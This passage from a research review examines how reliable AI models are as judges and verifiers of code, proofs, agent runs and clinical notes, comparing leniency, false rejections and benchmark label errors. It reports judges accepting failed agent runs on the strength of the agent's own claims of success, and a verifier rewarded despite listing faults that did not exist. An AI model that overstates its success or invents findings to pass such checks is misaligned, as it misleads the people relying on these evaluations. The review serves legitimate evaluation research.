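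Stronger models show the same tendency on average, but they vary widely. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, under three prompts. The judges marked 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, with access to the verified answers. They were right 96.5% of the time. Wrong acceptances made up 68% of their errors overall, but the share ranged from 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

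More detailed prompts made the judges stricter. The counts below are calculated from the error totals and leniency shares that Vaugrante and Hagendorff report. The judges gave about 12,000 verdicts per prompt.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Share of errors that were wrong acceptances | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Short, with examples | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
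| Long, with rules and examples | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

Prompting can clearly change this kind of leniency. The longest prompt removed about 81 wrong acceptances but added about 150 wrong rejections, and accuracy hardly changed.

These figures depend heavily on 47 ambiguous questions, which accounted for about four in five of the errors and which people had to settle by hand. For the other 553, the researchers treated a verdict shared by at least 90% of the judge designs as correct. If nearly every judge missed an error, their verdict would therefore have counted as correct, so the researchers could not have found the kind of shared blind spot that appeared in the programming feedback.

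*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having three people label each item independently. It tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating computers and phones. The judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, and even the best models had this bias. On a subset of hard cases, the average judge was right only 52% of the time. A lenient approval threshold alone is unlikely to explain such low accuracy.

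### Why a judge might lean towards yes

The most commonly suspected cause is training that rewards agreement. Developers typically finish training a model by optimising it for answers that are preferred by people, or by other models acting for them. If the raters like being agreed with, the model could learn to approve of whatever it reads. Jain and colleagues call the pattern "agreeableness", but the word describes the two rates, not their cause. They did not test how the pattern arises.

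A proper test would compare how the same model judges the same flawed work before and after this training. *Represented but misread* made that comparison for other judgments. Later training made models worse on average at recognising AI-written text, but several became better at judging negated statements. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the authorship judgments changed while the models were learning to imitate example dialogues, before any training on preferences. This shows that a judgment can become skewed without preference training, though preference training may still make judges lenient.

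There is better evidence that training can change the lean, whatever its cause. Sun and colleagues trained two judges to resist false claims of success, and the improvement carried over to benchmarks the judges were not trained on. In the trivia study, JudgeLM, a model trained for judging, had an L of only 0.19. By the formulas above, it would catch 94% of wrong answers, more than GPT-4 Turbo, but would also reject 26% of right ones.

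Judges may also take fluent prose as a sign of correctness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier findings that fake references and rich formatting sway judges. It also notes that judges may overlook a logical error if the final result is right. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of bias towards answers padded with harmless filler was 0.547 for a very small model and about 0.13 for the strongest models.

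Two of the studies above found that judges were persuaded by the work they were evaluating. Sun and colleagues found that judges relied more on the agent's own account of what it had done than on the screenshots. Laddha and colleagues traced many of one small judge's errors to solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. When the judge reasoned at length, it followed the student's steps and came to agree with them.

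Fluency doesn't fit the leniency view well, though. If good prose made a judge less suspicious of everything, a stricter threshold would correct for it. But if it makes flawed work look as good as sound work, the judge can't tell them apart at any threshold.

AI evaluators can be too lenient even without fluent writing to sway them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) used 210 short science answers written so that surface cues would be weak and the right verdict on each point would be certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked every answer against a list of ten elements and credited an average of 0.46 more elements per answer than it should have. Length was still a clue to quality, so the control for surface cues was imperfect.

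A third possible cause is that flaws are rare. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe poor texts as increasingly rare in model output and find that both models and crowdworkers had difficulty identifying them.

Leniency can be sensible when flaws are rare. To be right as often as possible, a judge should flag an item only when the evidence favours a flaw by more than (1 − b)/b to one, where b is the share of work that is flawed. When 7.5% of work is flawed, that ratio is about 12 to one. A judge with a d′ of 1.08 that followed this rule would flag only about 4% of flawed work and 0.2% of sound work. The judges in the programming study were therefore stricter than accuracy alone would justify. Selecting or training judges for accuracy on mostly sound work would push them towards approval.

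Expectations about rarity affect models' answers. When the prompts in *Represented but misread* stated how many texts came from an AI, most of the fully trained models shifted their answers by more than the stated odds warranted. But rarity in the test set cannot explain what Sun and colleagues found, because 57% of their runs were failures. If an expectation that failures are rare influenced the judges, it must have come from training.

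The simplest explanation is that AI judges approve answers when they are unsure. Thakur and colleagues concluded that the judges they tested tended to do this, especially the smaller models. Some judges accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question. The researchers suspect that those judges assessed the reference answer instead of the one they were supposed to mark.

Instructions can make weak judges more ready to approve. When Laddha and colleagues told judges to give partial credit and forgive minor errors, Llama 3.1 8B accepted wrong answers with plausible reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B barely changed.

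Not every AI judge leans toward approval. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), for example, a judge of legal answers wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Which way a judge leans probably depends on the model, the prompt and the task, and the evidence does not point to a single cause.

### What a stricter threshold should achieve

If leniency is the main problem, a stricter threshold for approval should catch many of the missed flaws with a tolerable number of false alarms. By the earlier bell-curve estimate, a typical judge from the programming study would more than double its detection rate if it flagged 20% of sound work. It would raise about six more false alarms for each additional flaw it caught.

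That trade-off could be worthwhile for clinical notes, where a missed allergy may injure someone, but not for programming homework. The number of false alarms per extra flaw caught also depends on the bell-curve assumption. If judges instead either know the answer or guess, as in the model from the trivia study, each extra percentage point of detection adds a full percentage point to the false alarm rate. With 925 valid outputs and 75 invalid ones, that is about 12 false alarms for each additional flaw caught.

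A usable threshold may also be hard to find. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), four judges estimated the probability that answers to factual questions were right. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, they accepted 62 to 87% of all answers, including 18 to 55% of the wrong ones. To bring acceptance down to 35%, three of the judges needed cutoffs between 0.97 and 0.998, and they had rated most of the rejected answers as probably right.

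The 35% target was strict. The reported rates imply that at least about 65% of the answers were right, so even a perfect judge would have had to reject roughly half of the right ones to meet it. A looser target would mean rejecting fewer right answers, but these judges rated more than a third of all answers 0.97 or higher. In that range, moving the cutoff by one or two hundredths could change the verdict on a large share of the answers, so anyone setting it would need labelled examples of both sound and flawed answers.

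## The view that evaluators reject too much sound work

In some studies of AI code review, the evaluators caught most faulty programs but also rejected many sound ones, so they seem better at finding flaws than at confirming quality.

### Correct programs rejected

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a written requirement and a short Python function, and asked whether the function met the requirement. The functions came from three public benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) and formed more than 700 pairs, each with one correct and one buggy program. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked any model that answered "no" to explain the fault and fix it.

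When the judges gave only a verdict, they rejected 41.9% of correct programs and accepted 11.5% of buggy ones, averaged over models and benchmarks. When they also had to explain and fix, they rejected 60.7% of correct programs and accepted 7.9% of buggy ones. When GPT-4o had to explain its verdicts on MBPP, the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to none, but the number of correct ones it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

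Taken at face value, these averages give a discrimination (d′) of about 1.4 for the shortest prompt and 1.1 for the longest, with thresholds (c) of about −0.5 and −0.8. The typical judge of programming feedback in the previous section had a similar d′ but a c of +1.2. Both groups told good work from bad about equally well, but the programming feedback judges approved work too readily, while the judges here approved it too rarely.

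Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations the models gave for rejecting correct programs. Nearly half (48.2%) alleged a fault in the program's logic, often without naming an input that would make it fail. Another 14.1% relied on an invented requirement, 13.2% alleged an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and 11.7% relied on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about speed or style were rare.

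An evaluator's false objection can be convincing. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked models to review short modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. One correct module shifts a 4-bit number to the left and stores the result in an 8-bit space. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected it with 98% confidence, claiming that the shift would keep only four bits. Shifting binary 1100 (12) three places should give 1100000 (96), but if the model were right, it would give 0000. The model had misapplied a real rule. Here, Verilog performs the shift at the width of the destination, so no bits are lost.

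### A replication with corrected labels

A false-alarm rate is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it. If a program labelled "correct" has a bug and a judge finds it, the finding counts as a false alarm.

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the study in November 2026 with six current models from six vendors, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag used the original programs and prompts, added Java translations of the HumanEval programs, and checked the labels by running every program against the strongest public tests available.

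The released MBPP test code defined three checks for each program but never called them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The original rejection rates came from the benchmark's labels rather than these tests, but the error meant that the tests could not expose wrong labels. When Farrag ran the checks, 26 of the 533 MBPP entries labeled correct failed.

Those 533 entries also contained only 91 different correct programs, each repeated about six times, so eight defective programs counted 46 times. More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs did not compile, mostly because of indentation errors, which the prompt had told the judges to ignore. In 28 cases, the program differed only in indentation from one that appeared to be correct, so a judge that followed its instructions and accepted the program was marked wrong.

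After this audit, 424 correct and 612 buggy programs remained. The six models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 16.0% when they also had to explain and fix. The verdict-only rate ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna.

Many of the remaining rejections were also right. Farrag compared the models' fixes with the "correct" Python programs on newly generated inputs and found 82 cases in which their outputs differed. In 64 of these, the input was valid under the requirement. The fix gave the required output in 57 of the 64, and the "correct" program in only 2.

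Further checks concentrated on the programs that the models had rejected. In all, 79 of the 424 "correct" programs failed on a valid input. One was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. For 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Others failed only at numeric limits, for example when a value became too large for a Java integer.

With these programs removed, the false-alarm rate was 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% with an explanation and fix. The models accepted 1.0% and 0.8% of the buggy programs, respectively.

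| Models and labels | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, released labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, same labels and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels, Java added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, defective programs removed | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Nearly three-quarters of the total drop comes between the first two rows, where the labels stay the same. Newer models are the obvious explanation, but Farrag also changed the sampling settings and system prompt and could not separate their effects.

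Label error cannot explain most of the original result. About 19% of the audited programs labeled "correct" turned out to be defective. Even if a quarter of the original programs labeled "correct" were defective and the older models rejected all of them, those models would still have rejected almost half of the sound programs under the longest prompt.

Label error matters much more for the newer models. They attached a usable fix to 406 rejections of programs that had passed the audit. Only 121 of those rejections were of programs that still counted as correct at the end, so about 70% of these apparent false alarms were correct rejections.

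The corrected rates may be slightly too low because the search concentrated on rejected programs. Defects in accepted programs are therefore more likely to have gone unnoticed, and each missed defect makes the judges look more accurate than they are. The false-alarm rates rise to 5.0% and 8.7% if programs that fail only at numeric limits count as correct.

The models still rejected sound programs more often than they accepted buggy ones, but both errors had become rare. If 10 of every 100 programs were buggy, judges that gave only a verdict would catch 9.9 of them and wrongly reject 3.3 sound ones. Judges that also wrote explanations and fixes would catch the same number but wrongly reject 5.3, so about a third of their rejections would be wrong. They would also give a developer about nine fixes that pass the tests.

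Being able to run code did not prevent false alarms. In a smaller trial, Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, execute programs while reviewing them. It accepted none of 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 audited correct ones (18.2%), some of which may have been defective. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it ran commands, it replaced the program with its own fix and tested only the fix, so the tests could not show that the original had failed.

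### The same pattern in hardware

Mahmud tested twelve models as judges on 114 pairs of Verilog modules. The two modules in each pair had the same specification, but one passed its simulation tests and the other failed. The judges saw one module at a time. Most of the bugs were mistakes made by code-writing models rather than faults planted by researchers.

Eleven of the twelve judges missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Together, the twelve judges made 325 wrong rejections and missed 59 bugs.

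| Judge | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Label error is unlikely to explain this spread. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only 2 of the correct modules while catching all but 4 of the bugs, and GPT-4.1 rejected 67 of the same correct modules. GPT-4.1 rejected most of the modules it reviewed but caught hardly any more bugs than Haiku, so it was worse at telling correct modules from buggy ones rather than merely stricter.

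Some labels were wrong, and most of these errors made the judges look too lenient. In six of the original 120 pairs, the "buggy" module was equivalent to the correct one and had failed only because of how the simulator worked. These six pairs accounted for half of the apparent missed bugs, and Mahmud removed them. All twelve judges rejected one of the remaining "correct" modules, apparently with good reason, since it contradicted a diagram in its specification.

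Some judges also flagged buggy modules for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them. Across all twelve judges, though, 94% of the explanations for correct detections named the real fault.

The prompt told judges not to assume that code with valid syntax was correct, which could have made them suspicious. But the judges of programming feedback had received a similar warning and still approved too much, so a warning alone does not determine whether a judge approves or rejects too much.

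The order of the verdict and the reason mattered more. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict first. When GPT-4.1 had to trace the code before giving its verdict, it rejected 19.3% of correct modules instead of 58.8%, though it also missed 8.8% of bugs instead of 1.8%. This may help explain why asking for explanations had the opposite effect on Jin and Chen's judges. Their prompts also asked for the verdict first, so the written explanation could not inform it, and having to find and fix a fault may have made the models more likely to report one.

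### How far this carries beyond short code

These code-review tasks share three features that make faults easier to find. The work is short, with Verilog modules of 6 to 134 lines and programs that were single functions. The judge has a written requirement to compare the work with. And for each fault, there is an input on which the program does the wrong thing.

In one of Farrag's examples, the witness makes the objection easy enough for anyone to check in a minute. Claude Haiku 5.5 reviewed a function that should find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It traced the call for 35 and 21, which led to a call for 14 and 21, and saw that the next call would be for 14 and 21 again, so the function would never finish.

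Even an omission can be demonstrated in this setting, because a function that lacks a required check fails on the input that needed the check. Among the buggy programs that Jin and Chen's judges correctly rejected, the judges' explanations identified the type of bug most often when logic was missing (81%). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the judges also described other bugs as missing logic, and the figure leaves out the bugs they failed to notice. Still, nothing in this result suggests that omissions are especially hard to diagnose in short code with a written requirement.

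The pattern is less consistent in code from real projects. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, used functions from such projects and models that are now old. Their best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 50% of faulty Java functions and rejected 28% of correct ones. In Python it accepted 35% of faulty functions and rejected 54% of correct ones. With the same prompt, the model was too lenient in Java and too strict in Python, and it was poor at telling correct functions from faulty ones in both languages.

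Evaluators of mathematics also err in both directions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews research on automated verifiers and concludes that model-based ones lean towards acceptance. One accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. But the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examines a small sample of 13 errors by a model that checked whether longer proofs were complete. In 10 of them, the model had accepted a proof that left out an important step, and in the other 3 it had been too strict. Unlike a missing check in a program, a missing step in a proof doesn't produce a wrong output. Most of the incomplete proofs used an approach that could plausibly have worked, so they didn't necessarily look wrong.

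False rejections occur in open-ended work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives an example in which an answer described the filters that a requirement asked for, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked the requirement as unmet because the answer did not explicitly call them a necessary measure. The study also gives examples of judges accepting reports that did not meet a requirement.

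False-alarm rates are harder to measure when no test can settle a disagreement between a judge and a label. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that a document relies on outdated rules. When readers checked 40 of the study's answers that were labeled correct, they judged only 23 of them correct. A judge that flagged the other 17 might have been right, so the study's false-alarm rates are probably too high.

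Work by coding agents falls between these cases because it is longer but tests can still settle whether it is right. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked models to review agents' code changes, which can look plausible while leaving out required behaviour. When the reviewers were given structured but unchecked evidence, they caught more defects but also rejected more sound changes, as they would under a stricter threshold. When they were given the official test results, five of the six reviewers improved on both counts, and two classified every change correctly. Reviewers rarely have such tests in practice, but the result suggests that they depend heavily on decisive evidence.

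Researchers could test this by removing the advantages of short code one at a time. They could show a judge the same sound and faulty functions alone and inside a change of several thousand lines, and with either the full requirement or only a general description of the code's purpose. They could also compare faults that a failing input can expose with faults that no input can expose, such as a gap in a proof. Experts who had not seen the verdicts would need to check a random sample of the accepted work as well as the rejected work, to avoid the bias in Farrag's corrected rates.

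If AI judges are simply strict, they should still catch most faults as the work gets longer and the requirements get vaguer, while also rejecting a lot of sound work. If they instead do well on short code because it gives them something definite to check, they should catch a smaller share of the faults as the work changes in these ways. The false-alarm rate alone can't show which explanation is right, because AI reviewers can be harsh about published papers and still miss flaws that researchers planted in them.

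## The view that stronger models and longer reasoning close the gap

Many of the judges described so far were small or old models, or had to answer immediately. On the hopeful view, this explains most of their failures, because finding a flaw takes more work than confirming a feature, and weak models that have to answer immediately don't do that work.

The case is strongest when the judge has all the information it needs. For example, a model with enough time could check a clinical note by searching the transcript for each statement in it. The newer models in Farrag's replication accepted only about 1% of short programs that had bugs.

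Better judges alone would not prove this view right, however, since omissions also have to catch up with commission errors.

### Training models to find faults

OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), was an early attempt to train a model specifically as a critic. The researchers started from a GPT-4 model and paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, and they rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings and used its predictions as the reward for training the critic.

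Inserting the bugs solved a labelling problem. Someone rating a critique of ordinary code may not notice what it missed, but a contractor who inserted a bug knows what the critic should have found. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than contractors did. McAleese and colleagues estimated that, without CriticGPT's special training, a model would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many.

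Preferences don't measure how many bugs a critic finds, though, and this critic also invented some. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and picking the one with the highest score, which was its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques with more spurious complaints.

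That is the trade-off between detection and false alarms, but training also improved the critic's discrimination, or its ability to tell real bugs from correct code. CriticGPT found more of the naturally occurring bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and a larger share of its complaints were true.

CriticGPT was also useful outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

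None of this tested omissions separately. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a passage it quotes from the answer, which suits errors of commission. A critic can attach a comment about a missing safety check to the line that needed it, but there may be no such line for a missing allergy.

CriticGPT's training relied on people to spot its invented bugs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, automated that job for mathematical proofs. Experts scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier, a model trained to judge proofs, had to list the problems in each proof and predict the score. As long as it used the right format, its reward was

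reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

Under this scheme, a verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score earned the full reward even if the faults it listed did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its predicted scores stayed the same.

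The design works because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues relied on this to label new proofs without human labelers. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. A proof counted as sound if no analysis produced a confirmed fault. More analyses caught more real faults, and the researchers report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments. The final system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a hard undergraduate mathematics competition.

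However, the meta-verifier checks only the faults that the verifier reports, so it can't catch those the verifier overlooks. If every verification attempt misses a flaw, the proof enters the training data labeled as sound, and more automated training could reinforce the tendency to miss similar flaws.

### Scores on mathematical proofs

Proofs are a demanding test for newer judges because no test input can reveal a gap in an argument. In earlier benchmarks such as ProcessBench, judges had to find only the first error in a solution. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts analyse whole proofs instead for *AdvancedMathBench*, because the first error is often trivial and the fatal one comes later. Their set contains 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The judges saw each problem with its proof and had to decide whether the proof was valid.

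The table shows six of the eleven judges. The last two columns give discrimination (d′) and threshold (c), calculated from the reported rates with the formulas given earlier.

| Judge | Undergraduate problems it could prove itself | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 37.9% | 3.6% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
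| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 70.6% | 21.9% | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 49.0% | 6.0% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 38.7% | 4.8% | 1.4 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.5 could prove three times as many undergraduate problems as the open model gpt-oss-120b. It rejected almost twice as many flawed proofs, but also more than four times as many sound ones. Under the bell-curve assumption, the two models were about equally good at telling sound proofs from flawed ones, and GPT-5.5 was stricter. Claude Opus 4.8, also a strong prover, was about as lenient as gpt-oss-120b.

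A comparison on 31 doctoral-level problems supports the same conclusion. Models that proved more of the problems also rejected more flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they tended to accept fewer sound ones (−0.49). Their proof-writing ability was only weakly correlated with their overall score as judges (0.21).

This result counts against the view that stronger models close the gap, but the benchmark may understate the differences between models. Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which another AI verifier had given inconsistent verdicts, which left out the easy cases where a strong judge might have stood out. Looking only at verdicts also obscures some differences in understanding. When a rejection counted only if the judge's reasons matched the experts' analysis, GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 73% to 55% and Opus 4.8's from 38% to 35%.

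On competition problems, stronger judges were better at telling sound proofs from flawed ones, almost entirely because they caught more of the flawed ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models. On average, the smaller models accepted 13.3 percentage points more of the flawed proofs, while the two groups' rates of rejecting sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

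Even so, the advantage was modest, with balanced accuracy ranging from 76.6% for the weakest model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini reached that top score at its low-reasoning setting, though more reasoning did make every model's verdicts more consistent. The ranking also did not hold on the advanced proofs, where GPT-5.2, one of the strong judges here, was the worst of the six at telling sound proofs from flawed ones. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because the model rejected so many sound proofs.

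Naik and colleagues also found that judges sometimes repeated a flawed proof's faulty step and approved it. In other cases, a judge invented a justification that the proof lacked, then passed the proof as complete. Greater mathematical skill could make this second mistake more likely, because a more skilled model can fill more gaps.

GPT-5.5's errors as a judge suggest a different problem, which is that it could detect missing steps but often misjudged whether they mattered. In the tests by Kong and colleagues, it rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them for trivial reasons such as a conventional omission or unusual notation. It also accepted 112 flawed proofs, 25 of which had "structural" errors, meaning the argument was incomplete or referred wrongly to earlier steps.

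Those structural errors are the closest this benchmark comes to omissions. A much weaker judge, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, missed 59 structural errors and 152 reasoning errors, while GPT-5.5 missed 25 and 74, respectively. The stronger judge missed 58% fewer structural errors and 51% fewer reasoning errors, so it improved at least as much on incomplete arguments as on faulty reasoning. This gives some support to the view that stronger models close the gap, though the structural category also includes errors other than omissions, and GPT-5.5's stricter threshold accounts for part of both reductions.

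Targeted training helped more than general ability. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert-labelled proofs and about 1,200 flawed proofs that models had repaired. The reward depended on giving the right reasons as well as the right verdict. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the model's detection rate rose from 51.6% to 77.0%, while its false-alarm rate fell from 23.9% to 18.6%. Using the table's formula, its d′ rose from about 0.8 to 1.6, compared with about 1.2 for GPT-5.5 on the same proofs. The sample is small, but a stricter threshold alone cannot raise detection while lowering false alarms.

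It is less clear how far such gains carry over to unfamiliar material. Experts labelled every step of the 200 AI-written proofs of competition problems in *Hard2Verify*. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used these labels to measure "coverage", the share of proofs in which a verifier finds every error. Its method improved coverage on research papers but only matched the baseline on the competition proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested 21 difficult proofs, and an ordinary judge caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The two it missed presented false mathematics, unfamiliar to the model, in a form that looked rigorous. Ten invalid proofs are too few for a reliable rate, but subtle flaws like these are the ones a stronger judge most needs to catch.

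### Faults found in real work

Current models also find errors that experts have missed. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes a search for mistakes in papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted each paper's main theorems and looked for explicit counterexamples. The researchers had each counterexample verified and classified by severity.

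| Worst finding in the paper | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge: the intent is clear but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |

The percentages correspond to about 39 papers with major errors in the earlier group and 2 in the later one. A false theorem in a posted paper is a serious fault, and its authors had presumably missed it. A counterexample also lets a reader confirm the fault without trusting the model.

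These counts don't give a detection rate. If b is the share of papers with a major error and D is the share of those errors that the model finds, the share of papers it reports is about b × D, assuming verification removes the false alarms. A result of 6% could mean that 6% of papers have a major error and the model finds all of them, or that 30% have one and the model finds a fifth.

The fall from 6.0% to 1.5% has the same ambiguity. Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed what it found, which would have lowered b. He also suggests that errors in partly AI-generated papers may be harder for a model to find, which would have lowered D. The counts alone are not enough to tell whether the papers improved or the checker missed a larger share of their errors.

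A search for counterexamples also finds only some kinds of fault. A counterexample can show that a theorem omits a condition it needs, but none exists if the theorem is true and its proof skips a necessary step.

*TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested models on research calculations in physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got one problem wrong, though at first it appeared to have failed several more. When the researchers consulted the experts who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in every case.

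*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. Experts re-graded the model's work on 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The original grading had rejected that work in 98 cases, and the experts attributed 86 of these rejections to errors in the benchmark and only 8 to the model. The paper also reports errors in 30 of the 50 questions in a benchmark on condensed matter physics.

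In both studies, the models exposed errors by solving the problems themselves rather than reviewing someone else's solutions. Astra reached its own answer, and people investigated when it differed from the expert's. If both had made the same error, they would not have disagreed. The results suggest that having a strong model redo the work and comparing the two results is a practical way to find hidden flaws. This could also catch some omissions, but it is expensive and works best when the work has a single right answer.

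A detection rate requires a list of faults that someone compiled independently of the model. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models to look for defects in benchmarks for AI agents, such as an instruction that names the wrong data file. In one benchmark, they reported 12 defects that its creators confirmed. Tu and colleagues note that this set cannot be used to measure how many defects the models missed, because it came from the models' own findings.

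For another benchmark, experts had separately reviewed 50 tasks and revised 17 of them, correcting 24 distinct problems. Five models together found 20 of the 24 (83.3%). This figure is much closer to a detection rate, though the experts may also have missed defects. It is a weak guide to false alarms, since a finding that was not on the experts' list could still have been right.

Larger counts have the same limitation. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to count mistakes in published AI papers. Such a count can show that errors are common, but not how many the checker missed. Researchers could run two checkers and use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many faults both missed. But that estimate assumes that the checkers miss different faults, and the judges of programming feedback tended to miss the same ones.

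### What longer reasoning adds

The claim about reasoning is easier to test, because researchers can vary how long a model thinks while keeping everything else the same. Fox and colleagues did this with their clinical notes, using 131 pairs with an omission and 20 with a commission error. The table gives paired discrimination scores for the omissions, with 0.5 being chance.

| Prompt given to the judge | No reasoning | High reasoning |
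|---|---|---|
| Check support and completeness, and give a score | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same, with a list of the facts to look for | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| A hand-written prompt with eight worked examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| An automatically optimised prompt that tells the judge to list the transcript's facts first | 0.546 | 0.669 |

With the plain prompt, medium reasoning gave 0.641, so more reasoning steadily helped. The optimised prompt gained most, probably because its instructions take many steps that the judge previously had no room to carry out. The hand-written prompt gained almost nothing. Reasoning is useful, but it depends on the judge having a procedure that can use the extra time.

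Longer reasoning did not close the gap. Fox and colleagues found that for every prompt given a reasoning budget, discrimination rose on commission errors as well as on omissions, and the gap widened. That comparison used only twenty commission pairs, too few to measure how much it widened. The optimised prompt was also tested on the full 495 pairs, where reasoning raised its discrimination from 0.549 to 0.670 on omissions and from 0.861 to 0.978 on commission errors, leaving the gap at 0.31.

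An unchanged difference in scores can be misleading here because scores on commission errors had much less room to improve. Reasoning removed about 84% of the shortfall from a perfect score on commission errors, but only about 27% on omissions. It did not help with omissions where the note still stated the full fact under another heading, and discrimination on those stayed between 0.50 and 0.55 with all four prompts.

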